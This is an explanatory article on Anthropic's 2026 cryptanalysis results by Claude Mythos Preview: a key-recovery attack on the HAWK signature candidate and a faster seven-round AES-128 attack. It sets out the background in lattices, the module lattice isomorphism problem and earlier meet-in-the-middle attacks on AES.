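# Claude Mythos Preview's attacks on the HAWK signature scheme and seven-round AES-128

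## Digital signatures, block ciphers and how attacks on them are measured

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break cryptographic schemes. Its language model Claude Mythos Preview did most of the work on both. One result is an attack that recovers secret keys in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US government was considering as a future standard. The other is an attack on a shortened version of the AES-128 cipher, which scrambles its input in seven rounds instead of the full ten. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack on that version. Neither result affects encryption in use, since HAWK was only a candidate and the new AES attack does not work on the full cipher. Anthropic said in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that no production software would have to change.

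### Signatures, keys and quantum computers

A digital signature lets anyone check who sent a message and whether it has changed since. The signer uses a secret key to produce the signature, a string of data that is valid only for that message, and everyone else uses a matching public key to check it. Browsers run this check when they connect to a secure website, to make sure they have reached the real one. Anyone can see the public key, so the scheme's security depends on nobody being able to work out the secret key from it.

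Working backwards from the public key to the secret key is called key recovery. It is about the worst thing that can happen to a signature scheme, because whoever has the secret key can sign anything in the owner's name. In HAWK, the secret key is a two-by-two matrix B whose entries are long lists of whole numbers. The public key is the product Q = B\*B, where B\* is a mirrored copy of B (its conjugate transpose). In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Anthropic's paper on the attack, Straznickas and Weis define key recovery as finding any matrix B′ with B′\*B′ = Q. Many matrices satisfy that equation, and an attacker can use any of them to forge signatures that pass the check, so the owner's exact key isn't needed.

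Most signatures in use today are of two older types, RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. RSA relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but splitting the product back into them is hard. In elliptic-curve signatures, of which ECDSA is the best known, the signer repeats a step along a curve a secret number of times and publishes only the end point, from which the secret number is hard to recover. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently. Each problem has a hidden period, a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval, and a quantum computer can use interference to find it without the long search an ordinary computer needs. In July 2026 no quantum computer was large enough to run Shor's algorithm against real keys, but replacing the world's cryptography takes many years, so the work has to start early.

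The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has spent most of a decade choosing "post-quantum" replacements, which run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum computers. NIST has finished two signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and was still standardizing a third scheme, Falcon, in July 2026. SLH-DSA builds signatures from hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly, while ML-DSA and Falcon use lattices. In 2022 NIST called for additional signature schemes, and HAWK was submitted in response. HAWK also uses lattices, but its security rests on a different lattice problem.

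### Counting work in powers of two

Cryptographers write the number of operations an attack takes as a power of two, because it can be dozens of digits long. If the best known attack on a scheme takes about 2^b operations, the scheme has b bits of security. Finding a 128-bit key by trying every possibility takes up to 2^128 attempts, so a cipher with a 128-bit key has 128 bits of security if no better attack is known.

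The notation can make a trivial gain and a devastating one look alike. A machine that performs a trillion operations a second would need about 11 billion billion years to complete an attack that requires 2^128 operations. Removing one bit, to get 2^127, halves the time to a little over 5 billion billion years, which is still impractical. Halving the *number* of bits, to get 2^64, reduces the number of operations to its square root, and the same machine finishes in about seven months. A speed-up of 200 to 800 times, as in the AES result, removes roughly eight to ten bits from the exponent.

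Attacks are also measured by how the number of steps grows with the key length, n. An attack that takes n^3 steps is polynomial, and doubling n multiplies the work by eight. An attack that takes 2^(n/2) steps is exponential, and going from n = 128 to n = 256 raises the work from 2^64 to 2^128 steps. The honest user's work grows only polynomially, so users can stay ahead of an exponential attack by moving to longer keys and accepting somewhat slower software. Longer keys add very little protection against a polynomial attack, which is why Shor's algorithm would break RSA at any practical key length.

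The HAWK attack is exponential. Anthropic estimated that HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its old level of security, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. Whether an attack is exponential matters less for AES, because AES has only a few fixed key lengths and cryptographers compare any attack on it with trying every key.

### Lattices and the shortest vector problem

The corners of the squares on an endless sheet of squared paper form a two-dimensional lattice. Two arrows start at one corner, called the origin, with one reaching one square to the right and the other one square up. These arrows form a basis because every corner can be reached by taking whole numbers of steps along them, forwards or backwards.

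The same dots have infinitely many other bases. One consists of the arrows (4, 3), four squares right and three up, and (3, 2), three right and two up. These arrows also lead to every dot, which is hard to see because they are long and point in almost the same direction. Subtracting the second from the first gives (1, 1), and subtracting that twice from (3, 2) gives (1, 0), one square to the right. No arrow between two dots is shorter, so this calculation solves an instance of the shortest vector problem (SVP), which asks for the shortest nonzero vector of a lattice, given only an awkward basis.

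Finding the shortest vector in a lattice is easy in two dimensions, but nobody can do it in several hundred. If the shortest vector uses each basis vector at most once, forwards or backwards, there are nine combinations to try with two basis vectors and 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, with a hundred. The best algorithms, called sieves, are much more efficient than trying every combination. They collect many lattice vectors, look for pairs that point in nearly the same direction, and subtract one from the other to get a shorter vector, repeatedly. Such pairs are rarer in higher dimensions because there are more directions a vector can point in, so the number of vectors a sieve needs grows exponentially with the dimension. By one standard estimate, which Straznickas and Weis use, a sieve in dimension d takes about 2^(0.292 × d) steps, so the work doubles with every three or four extra dimensions.

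Attackers seldom have to solve SVP in the full dimension of a lattice. The usual method takes a block of neighbouring basis vectors, solves SVP within that block and puts the short vector it finds into the basis. It then moves along by one vector and repeats, making many passes over the basis. Larger blocks yield shorter vectors but require exponentially more computation, so the difficulty of an attack depends on the smallest block size that exposes the secret. HAWK comes in three sizes. HAWK-256 is a practice target for cryptanalysts, while HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are proposed for real use. HAWK's designers calculated that an attacker would need block sizes of 211, 452 and 940 respectively. By the estimate above, a single SVP computation at those sizes takes about 2^62, 2^132 and 2^274 operations.

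These exponents depend on what one counts. For HAWK-512, the 2^132 becomes 2^141 when counted in elementary logic operations, or gates. HAWK's specification then allows for 512, or 2^9, such computations, which brings the total to 2^150. All three numbers describe the same attack on the same key, so a before-and-after comparison is meaningful only if both figures use the same measure. Anthropic was loose about this when it announced that the work needed to attack HAWK-256 had fallen from 2^64 to 2^38. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), published on the security site PostQuantum, pointed out that this pair does not appear in the paper's table of work estimates, which gives 2^62 and 2^38 by one measure and 2^74 and 2^52 by the other.

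The computation an attack requires grows exponentially with the block size, so halving the block size reduces the computation to roughly its square root. The new attack on HAWK comes close to halving the block size. For HAWK-512, it requires solving SVP in dimension 257, whereas the designers had assumed 452.

### Block ciphers and their rounds

Unlike a signature, a block cipher lets two parties who already share a secret key keep their messages private. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001, uses the key to turn each 16-byte block into 16 bytes that look random, and the same key reverses the process. AES-128 uses a 128-bit key.

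AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds, and its strength comes from this repetition. In a round, the cipher replaces each byte with another from a fixed table, moves the bytes around, combines them in groups of four and mixes in key material. A single round is easy to undo. After two rounds, every byte of the output depends on every byte of the input, and each further round makes any remaining pattern harder to detect.

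Cryptanalysts have made almost no progress against all ten rounds of AES-128. The best attack on the full cipher saves only about two bits compared with trying every key, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*. Researchers learn little about the cipher's strength from a failed attack on ten rounds, so they reduce the number of rounds until an attack works. The substantial attacks on AES-128 reach seven rounds, which leaves a margin of three rounds. An attack on eight rounds would reduce that margin. Claude's result leaves it unchanged but makes the seven-round attack more efficient. Researchers still care about such results because a technique that works on seven rounds may one day extend to more.

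They also assume a powerful attacker. In the usual setting, called chosen-plaintext, the attacker can pick any inputs, have the victim encrypt them under the unknown key and see the outputs. A cipher that resists this attacker will also resist an eavesdropper who has less to work with. The seven-round attack assumes 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which would take a victim encrypting a trillion blocks a second more than a trillion years to supply. Attacks are measured by their running time and memory use as well as the data they need. The seven-round attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack, a type that saves time by looking values up in an enormous table. The speedup of 200 to 800 times applies only to running time, and the attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts.

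### Flaws in a design and bugs in code

Most real-world failures of cryptography come from mistakes in implementing a sound algorithm, such as skipping a check, and can be fixed with a patch. A flaw in the design, however, is present in every correct implementation. The HAWK attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematics that the designers chose, so even a flawless implementation is vulnerable. The designers would have to change the parameters or the scheme itself to fix it.

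Design flaws vary in severity. In 2022, an attack that took about an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, at the full size its designers had intended for use. HAWK lost much of its claimed security, but its proposed sizes remained impractical to attack. The PostQuantum analysis also classes the AES result as a design weakness. That is a little harsh, because the designers of AES chose ten rounds so that attacks on fewer would do no harm.

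### Claude Mythos Preview

Before July, the model was famous for finding bugs in code. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose language model, with no special training in cryptanalysis or hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, wrote that its skill at breaking into software had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In one of their tests, on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times; Anthropic's previous best model did so twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries. All were coding errors, and some would have let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private traffic. In July, Anthropic reported for the first time that the model had found weaknesses in cryptographic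 algorithms themselves.

The public never got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Warning that such abilities could soon spread to people who would misuse them, the company gave the model to large technology firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could repair their own systems first. On 2 June it began extending access to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

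By the time the cryptanalysis results came out, Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's newest model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that on 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Claude Mythos 5 to the partners who already had Mythos Preview. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker one. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. Both new models went offline on 12 June because of US export controls, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records their return on 1 July. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Mythos Preview as deprecated from 9 June, meaning it still worked for those with access but Anthropic no longer recommended it.

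## HAWK and the attacks it withstood, 2022 to May 2026

Most lattice schemes start from a complicated lattice and publish a basis that makes its short vectors hard to find. In 2022 the cryptographers Léo Ducas and Wessel van Woerden proposed starting from a well-known lattice and hiding how it has been rotated. Later that year, *Hawk* (Ducas, Postlethwaite and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a practical signature scheme using the simplest lattice available, the square grid extended to hundreds of dimensions.

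### A hidden rotation

The arrows (4, 3) and (3, 2) form a basis of the lattice on squared paper. Three numbers describe their lengths and the angle between them without revealing their directions. The squared lengths are 4² + 3² = 25 and 3² + 2² = 13, and the inner product, 4 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 18, then fixes the angle. These numbers, arranged in a two-by-two table, make up the Gram matrix of the basis.

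Finding a set of arrows from its Gram matrix is an example of the lattice isomorphism problem. On squared paper it takes a few minutes of trial and error. Exactly eight pairs of whole-number arrows fit 25, 18 and 13. They are the original pair and the seven others made by turning or reflecting the grid, such as (3, 4) and (2, 3). HAWK has the same kind of ambiguity, so a forger can use any B′ with B′\*B′ = Q in place of the owner's B.

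HAWK-512 uses a grid of 1,024 dimensions. An ordinary Gram matrix of that size has about a million entries, far too many for a public key, so the designers added structure. The scheme's specification, *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), defines this structure using polynomials with n whole-number coefficients, under the rule that X^n equals −1. Multiplying a polynomial by X moves every coefficient one place along and brings the last one to the front with its sign flipped. After 2n such moves the coefficients are back where they started, so X behaves like a root of unity, a number with some power equal to 1. A cyclotomic ring is a ring (a system with addition and multiplication) that comes from a root of unity. In HAWK n is 256, 512 or 1,024, so its ring is a power-of-two cyclotomic ring.

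The secret key B consists of four of these lists, with f and g in the first column and F and G in the second. In HAWK-512 each coefficient of f and g is a random whole number between −4 and 4, usually close to zero. The key generator then looks for fairly small F and G that satisfy fG − gF = 1. This equation ensures that the two columns and their shifted copies form a basis of the whole grid. B is a short basis because its entries are small. The public key Q = B\*B is the Gram matrix, compressed from a million numbers to four lists. The owner publishes only two of these lists because the other two can be computed from them.

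A lattice whose vectors are pairs of ring elements is a module lattice of rank two. The module lattice isomorphism problem (module-LIP) is to find B, or an equivalent matrix, from Q.

To sign a message with HAWK-512, the owner hashes it together with some random data into 1,024 bits. The owner must then produce a vector that is short when measured with Q and has odd entries where the hash has ones and even entries where it has zeros. This is a hard lattice problem without B. The owner uses B to translate the pattern of odd and even entries into the plain coordinates of the grid, then chooses a small odd or even number for each coordinate separately to match the translated pattern. Translating the result back gives the vector for the signature, and anyone can check its length using only Q.

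### The case for HAWK

Choosing coordinates this way takes only whole-number arithmetic and two fixed tables, one for even numbers and one for odd. Falcon, the most compact lattice signature that NIST had already selected, needs floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions to limited precision. Many small chips have no hardware for that. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), an analysis on the PostQuantum site, explains that it is also hard to write floating-point code whose running time reveals nothing about the key.

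HAWK's size was less of an advantage over Falcon than over ML-DSA:

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 1,024 | 555 | 1,579 |
| Falcon-512 | 897 | 666 | 1,563 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3,732 |

A HAWK-512 signature is about a sixth smaller than Falcon's, but its public key is larger, so the combined sizes are almost equal. Speed was the stronger argument for HAWK. *Hawk* reported signing four times as fast as Falcon on ordinary PC processors, and 15 times as fast where floating-point hardware was unavailable. HAWK-512 also ran in 14 kibibytes of memory, little enough for the chips in cheap embedded devices.

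On such devices an attacker may be able to measure the chip's power use while it signs. Bos and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had an efficient way to apply masking, the standard defence, to the step that picks random coordinates. Other researchers had demonstrated power-measurement attacks on that step. They had also shown low-overhead countermeasures that stopped those attacks, but without a general proof of security.

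The specification offered HAWK-512 for the lowest of NIST's five security categories and HAWK-1024 for the highest. HAWK-1024 has a 2,440-byte public key and 1,221-byte signatures.

### A lattice scheme in a search for alternatives

NIST announced in July 2022 that it would call for more signature schemes, largely to reduce its dependence on lattices. Two of the three schemes it had just chosen were based on lattices. According to *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024), NIST would consider another lattice scheme only if it had a large performance advantage over both ML-DSA and Falcon.

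NIST issued the formal call in September 2022. It received 50 submissions by the deadline of 1 June 2023 and accepted 40, seven of them based on lattices. In October 2024 it advanced 14 schemes to a second round, including only one lattice scheme, HAWK. On 14 May 2026 it cut the field to nine, and HAWK was still the only lattice scheme. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) puts the length of the third round at about two years.

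NIST explained its choices in an internal report, IR 8610, *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026). Straznickas and Weis quote its request for more analysis of HAWK's assumptions, particularly of module-LIP in "the specific structure of cyclotomic number fields". NIST wrote that the earlier attacks on module-LIP "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's fields.

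In the mailing-list thread that began with NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson pointed to another line from the report, which called a fuller understanding of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" a primary challenge. He inferred that NIST was unlikely to standardize HAWK without a further round. Daniel Apon read the line as an assignment to the world's researchers, whose findings NIST would judge.

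### Attacks on module-LIP

In 2002, Craig Gentry and Michael Szydlo published a polynomial-time algorithm for the rank-one version of module-LIP, in which the secret is a single ring element instead of a pair. The algorithm was part of an attack on an early lattice signature scheme, and Hendrik Lenstra and Alice Silverberg later generalised it. HAWK's designers chose rank two because of this history. The rank-two problem had also arisen before HAWK, because signatures in an older scheme called NTRUSign leaked the Gram matrix of the secret key. Attackers eventually broke NTRUSign without solving module-LIP.

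In 2024, Guilhem Mureau, Alice Pellet-Mary and two colleagues made the first serious advance on rank two, a polynomial-time attack that worked only over totally real number fields. A number field consists of all the numbers that ordinary arithmetic can produce from fractions and a root of some polynomial. It is totally real if all the polynomial's roots are real numbers, as with X² − 2, whose roots are √2 and −√2. HAWK's field is not totally real. Its polynomial, X^n + 1, has no real roots because n is even and an even power of a real number is never negative.

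That difference matters because the first entry of Q is f\*f + g\*g, where the star stands for complex conjugation, which flips the sign of a number's imaginary part. In a totally real field conjugation changes nothing, so the entry is f² + g², and an attacker who splits this known quantity into its two squares has found the secret. Whole numbers show how few possible splits there can be. The prime 1,009, for example, is 28² + 15² and, apart from order and signs, no other sum of two squares.

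In HAWK's field, f and g each have a real and an imaginary part, so the equation has four squares. Counting order and signs, 1,009 can be written as a sum of two squares in 8 ways and as a sum of four squares in 8,080 ways. For larger primes, the number of ways with two squares never exceeds 8, while the number with four squares grows in proportion to the prime. Chevignard and Mureau (2025) concluded that HAWK's list of candidates would very probably be too long to search, which ruled out a direct extension of the 2024 attack.

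In December 2024 Hengyi Luo and three colleagues damaged a different part of HAWK's security argument. The designers had linked forgery to a second problem, the one-more shortest vector problem. An attacker receives many short vectors, much as an eavesdropper collects signatures, and must produce another that is not an obvious variation on one of them. The definition has to list the obvious variations because some changes, such as reversing a vector, easily give another short vector. HAWK's original list contained only multiplication by powers of X. Luo and colleagues found another symmetry, the symplectic automorphism, which anyone can calculate from Q. Its counterpart on squared paper is the quarter-turn, which takes (x, y) to (y, −x). Applying the symmetry to any of the given vectors produces a new one of the same length, which solved the problem as the designers had defined it.

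This did not let anyone forge a signature. The designers had proved that a forger could solve the one-more problem, but solving that problem does not necessarily let someone forge. A forger needs a short vector that matches the hash of a new message, and a turned vector would match only by luck. In version 1.1 of the specification, dated 5 February 2025, Bos and colleagues added the new symmetry to the list and found that their proof held with essentially the same numbers.

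The designers also acknowledged that even the amended problem is easy at HAWK's actual key sizes, because the first column of the secret key is short enough to count as a solution, and its coordinates in the public description are (1, 0). Avoiding this would have required larger keys. The designers therefore took the proof as evidence that the general design was sound. They set the key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need, so HAWK's concrete security depended on nobody finding a better attack.

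*Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP* (2025), by Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden, a member of HAWK's design team, extended the 2024 attack to every number field with at least one real embedding. Such a field is defined by a polynomial with at least one real root, such as X³ − 2, which has one real root and two complex ones. The algorithm runs in polynomial time on a quantum computer, but it does not apply to fields with no real embedding, such as HAWK's.

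Chevignard, Mureau and colleagues, in *A reduction from Hawk to the principal ideal problem* (2025), found a method that did apply to HAWK's field but left the last step in recovering the key unsolved. They used quaternions, an extension of the complex numbers in which the order of multiplication matters. Packing a pair such as f and g into a single quaternion turns a rank-two problem into something like a rank-one problem. An attacker can calculate from the public key the ideal that the secret generates, which is roughly the set of all the secret's multiples. The attacker must then find the generator. Gentry and Szydlo's algorithm does this in the rank-one case, where the order of multiplication makes no difference, but nobody had a version that worked for quaternions.

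Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) have since tried to supply the missing step. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* announced a polynomial-time key recovery that relied on four unproved assumptions about numbers, but they had not implemented it. Saarinen (2026) implemented the attack in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time*, and his experiments suggested that its running time grows exponentially. He traced the failure to the fourth assumption.

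Straznickas and Weis later pointed out that, as far as they knew, all this work on module-LIP had used only one symmetry of the number field, complex conjugation, although HAWK's field has others.

### What one more symmetry would do

In 2025 van Gent and Ludo Pulles, another of HAWK's designers, studied symmetries of the lattice itself in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*. An automorphism is a symmetry that maps a lattice onto itself and preserves lengths. Luo's discovery had left open whether an attacker could calculate any more automorphisms.

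Squared paper has eight automorphisms. One is the quarter-turn, which leaves only the origin in place. Another swaps the coordinates, taking (x, y) to (y, x), and leaves every point of the form (x, x) in place. These fixed points form a lattice with one dimension instead of two.

An attacker who knew the swap could use it without knowing which way the grid was turned. Suppose the secret arrows are again (4, 3) and (3, 2), and the attacker knows only the Gram numbers 25, 18 and 13 and how the swap acts on steps along the arrows. It moves a point a steps along the first arrow and c steps along the second to the point 6a + 5c steps along the first and −7a − 6c along the second. A point stays put exactly when c = −a, so the first arrow minus the second is a fixed vector. The Gram numbers give its squared length as 25 − 2 × 18 + 13 = 2.

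The attacker has now found a vector of length √2 without searching. It is (1, 1), although the attacker can't see that. The public quarter-turn takes it to (1, −1), and adding the two vectors gives (2, 0), which is twice a vector of length 1. Another quarter-turn gives the other axis of the grid, and with both axes the attacker has an equivalent key.

Van Gent and Pulles proved that much the same happens in HAWK. Given any automorphism outside the known ones, an attacker can construct, in polynomial time, a lattice of at most half the original dimension that contains a vector of length at most √2, which leads to the key. The attacker must still search for that vector, but in a much smaller space. By the usual rules of thumb for lattice reduction, the block size needed to attack HAWK-512 falls from about 512 (452 by the designers' finer estimate) to 257, which roughly halves the bits of security.

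Any reordering of the coordinates, with any choice of sign changes, is an automorphism of the grid, and in 1,024 dimensions the number of these automorphisms has almost 3,000 digits. Only 2,048 of them were known to be computable from a HAWK-512 public key: the multiplications by powers of X and their combinations with Luo's symmetry. None of these helps an attacker. Except for the one that leaves every vector unchanged, each eventually reverses every vector when repeated, as two quarter-turns do, so its only fixed point is the origin.

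An automorphism picked at random from the rest would be far more damaging than the theorem requires. Van Gent and Pulles calculated that its fixed lattice would have at most about seven dimensions on average, and finding a short vector in such a small lattice is trivial. They thought an attacker was more likely to find a highly structured automorphism, for which they could guarantee only that the dimension would be halved.

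Van Gent and Pulles took the theorem mainly as good news for HAWK. If finding another automorphism were easy, module-LIP would be much easier than cryptographers believed, so finding one was probably hard. The argument depends on that belief being right, and they acknowledged that module-LIP might instead be easier than people assumed. Their slides for a June 2025 workshop in Bordeaux described one world in which someone finds a new automorphism and HAWK is insecure, and another in which nobody can feasibly find one. Their paper stated that the work did not affect HAWK's security. They knew of no way to calculate another automorphism from a public key, but Mythos Preview later found a way to do so.

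## Attacks on seven-round AES-128 before 2026

Cryptographers have studied AES for far longer than HAWK. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed AES in the late 1990s. Until Mythos Preview's result, the fastest attack on seven rounds of AES-128 dated from 2013 and built on a 2008 observation about four rounds of AES.

### One round of AES

AES arranges its 16-byte block in a grid of four rows and four columns. Before the first round it adds 16 bytes of key to the grid by XOR, which is binary addition without carrying. Each round then has four steps:

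1. Byte substitution replaces every byte with another from a fixed table, the S-box.
2. The row shift moves the second row one place to the left, the third two places and the fourth three. Bytes that drop off the left edge return on the right.
3. Column mixing replaces the four bytes of each column with four weighted sums of them, so a change in one byte alters all four.
4. Key addition XORs a 16-byte round key into the grid.

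The last round leaves out the column mixing. A fixed procedure called the key schedule derives all the round keys from the 128-bit key, and anyone who learns one complete round key can work out the others.

The S-box is the only nonlinear part of AES. Without it, an attacker could find the key by solving linear equations. The S-box's 256 entries come from a formula. AES treats bytes as elements of a finite field, a set of 256 numbers that is closed under addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero). Addition is XOR, and multiplication follows a special rule that keeps every product within one byte.

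The S-box first replaces a byte with its inverse, the element that gives 1 when multiplied by that byte. The inverse of 2 is 141, because 2 × 141 = 1 in this field. Zero has no inverse, so it stays zero. The S-box then applies an affine map, which replaces each bit of the result with an XOR of several bits and then XORs in the constant 99. An input of 2 comes out as 119.

In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Anthropic's paper on the new attack, Nasr and Carlini give two reasons for this design. It provably resists differential cryptanalysis, which follows how the difference between two inputs changes from round to round. A short formula also leaves the designers little room to hide a weakness in the table.

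Attackers can still use differences to learn byte values. If they know the difference between two bytes entering an S-box and the difference between the two bytes leaving it, they can look up which byte values fit. About half of all combinations of input and output differences have no fitting values, and nearly all the rest have two, so the average is one. The attacks from 2010 onwards rely on this.

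### What four rounds can produce

Suppose an attacker encrypts 256 inputs that differ only in one byte, which takes every possible value, and records one byte of each output. There are 2^2048 possible sequences of 256 bytes, but Demirci and Selçuk showed in *A Meet-in-the-Middle Attack on 8-Round AES* (2008) that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them, because 25 bytes determine the whole sequence.

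The number 25 comes from how a change in the first byte spreads. After one round, the change has reached the four bytes of one column, and the attacker must know their values to follow it through the next S-boxes. After another round it has reached all 16 bytes, which adds 16 unknowns. Only four bytes then feed into the output byte the attacker is watching, which adds four more. The last unknown is the key byte added to that output.

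This makes a meet-in-the-middle attack possible. The attacker computes all 2^200 sequences in advance and stores them in a table. The seven rounds split into a four-round core with one round before it and two after it. The attacker guesses ten key bytes, just enough to choose plaintexts that enter the core in the right form and to decrypt the ciphertexts back to the core's output. The guess is almost certainly right if the resulting sequence is in the table, and wrong otherwise.

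The attack needed only 2^32 chosen plaintexts, and the search for the key took 2^80 steps. But building the table took 2^208 steps and storing it took about 2^206 units of memory, so the attack was far slower than trying every AES-128 key, which takes 2^128 steps. It did work on seven rounds of AES-256, which has a longer key, and on AES-192 if the attacker stored only part of the table and repeated the search until a stored sequence turned up.

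In their conference slides, Demirci and Selçuk credit Orhun Kara with a further shortcut, which is to XOR every entry of the sequence with the first entry to cancel a constant byte. Derbez and Fouque explain in *Exhausting Demirci-Selçuk Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks against Reduced-Round AES* that the attacker can use this to drop one unknown byte from either the table or the guesses. The later attacks dropped the byte from the table, which left 24 unknown bytes there, and still required guessing the other byte.

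### Shrinking the table

*Improved Single-Key Attacks on 8-round AES* (Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir, 2010) introduced two ideas that extended the method to AES-128. One was to replace the sequence with a multiset, which records how often each value occurs but not the order. One of the ten guessed key bytes only changes the order of the sequence, so the attacker no longer needs to guess it, which reduces the work of the search by a factor of 256. A multiset also takes up a quarter of the space of the sequence.

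Their other idea, differential enumeration, was to store only the sequences that come from a message in a pair whose difference follows a set pattern through the core. The difference starts in one byte, spreads to four and then to all 16, and shrinks back to four and then to one. For such a pair, the differences entering and leaving the middle layer of S-boxes can each take only about 2^32 values. Each combination of the two gives one solution on average for the 16 bytes in the middle, so those bytes take about 2^64 values instead of 2^128.

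Saving this memory required a lot of data, because the attacker has to encrypt about 2^113 chosen plaintexts to find one pair that follows the pattern. The table still had about 2^127 entries. Dunkelman and colleagues stored only part of it and repeated the search, which balanced data, time and memory at 2^116 each.

In 2013, Derbez, Fouque and Jean showed in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* that most entries in this table could never occur. The pattern also restricts the eight bytes outside the middle layer, so that ten bytes determine all 24. Five of the ten are the one-byte difference at the start of the core and the four state bytes it reaches next. The other five are the corresponding bytes at the end of the core. The attacker calculates forwards from the first five to get the difference entering the middle S-boxes, and backwards from the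 other five to get the difference leaving them. Looking up those two differences gives the 16 bytes of the middle layer.

To build the table, the attacker goes through all 2^80 values of the ten bytes. For each one, the attacker computes the middle of the core, traces 255 differences through to the output and stores the resulting multiset. Building the table takes about as long as 2^84 encryptions, and storing it takes 2^82 blocks of 16 bytes.

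### Where 2^105 and 2^99 come from

Once the table was this small, the most demanding step was finding a pair that followed the pattern, which still took 2^113 chosen plaintexts. Derbez and colleagues loosened the pattern so that the difference could start in two bytes of the core instead of one. The attacker can then choose plaintexts in batches of 2^64, in which eight bytes take every possible combination of values and the other eight stay fixed. Each batch contains about 2^127 pairs.

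A pair is a candidate only if its two ciphertexts agree in 12 particular bytes. That happens by chance with probability 2^-96, which leaves about 2^31 candidates per batch. To follow the pattern, a candidate must also have a four-byte difference shrink to one byte at three points. Each has probability 2^-24, so only one candidate in 2^72 succeeds. Collecting 2^72 candidates takes 2^41 batches of 2^64 plaintexts each, or 2^105 chosen plaintexts in total.

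The attacker must then test nine key bytes against every candidate. Four belong to the key added before the first round and four to the last round key. The ninth is a fixed combination of four bytes from the second-to-last round key. The pair's difference must shrink or spread correctly in the outer rounds, which leaves only about 2^8 possibilities for each group of four bytes. Nothing restricts the ninth byte, so the attacker tries all 2^8 values.

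That makes 2^24 guesses for each candidate. For each guess, the attacker partly decrypts 256 ciphertexts, and each partial decryption takes about 1/32 of the work of an encryption. The total work is 2^72 × 2^24 × 2^8 ÷ 2^5 = 2^99 encryptions. A wrong guess has a negligible chance of matching the table, so a match reveals nine correct key bytes. Recovering the rest takes little extra work.

The looser pattern adds an eleventh byte to the table, which grows to 2^90 blocks, or about 20 billion billion billion bytes. Derbez and colleagues also described a version with 256 tables, which covers more positions for the differences. It takes the same time and needs 1/256 as much data but 256 times as much memory.

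### Rival attacks

Another line of work rules out keys using differences that can never occur. If a guess of the outer key bytes implies that a pair passed through four rounds with an impossible change in its difference, the guess is wrong. With enough pairs, few keys remain. Jiqiang Lu and three colleagues published such an attack on seven-round AES-128 in 2008, with a running time of 2^117.2. Nasr and Carlini are therefore wrong to call the 2^116 attack of 2010 the first that was faster than trying every key.

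Impossible-differential attacks also improved. In 2021, Leurent and Pernot showed in *New Representations of the AES Key Schedule* that the AES-128 key schedule splits into four independent calculations on 32 bits each, a property that had gone unnoticed for 20 years. With this property, an attacker needs less computation to rebuild the full key from scattered bytes of the first and last round keys, and so can start with less data. Leurent and Pernot called the gain modest. They also corrected the step count of an earlier impossible-differential attack from 2^106.88 to 2^113.

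*New Key-Recovery Attack on Reduced-Round AES* (2022), by Bardeh and AES co-designer Rijmen, added a third type of attack, based on related pairs whose differences vanish in the same places after four rounds. It set no record, but they considered it more general because it doesn't depend on the key schedule, although Derbez and colleagues had said the same of their basic attack.

The table gives time in encryptions and memory in 16-byte blocks.

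| Attack on seven-round AES-128 | Type | Chosen plaintexts | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunkelman and colleagues, 2010 | Meet-in-the-middle | 2^116 | 2^116 | 2^116 |
| Mala and colleagues, 2010 | Impossible differential | 2^106.2 | 2^110.2 | 2^90.2 |
| Derbez and colleagues, 2013 | Meet-in-the-middle | 2^105 | 2^99 | 2^90 |
| The same with 256 tables | Meet-in-the-middle | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^98 |
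| Leurent and Pernot, 2021 | Impossible differential | 2^104.9 | 2^110.9 | 2^71.9 |
| Bardeh and Rijmen, 2022 | Zero difference | 2^110.2 | 2^110.2 | 2^110.2 |

The best attack depends on whether the attacker is most limited by time, data or memory. The two versions from 2013 are the fastest, and the one with 256 tables also needs the least data. Leurent and Pernot's attack needs by far the least memory.

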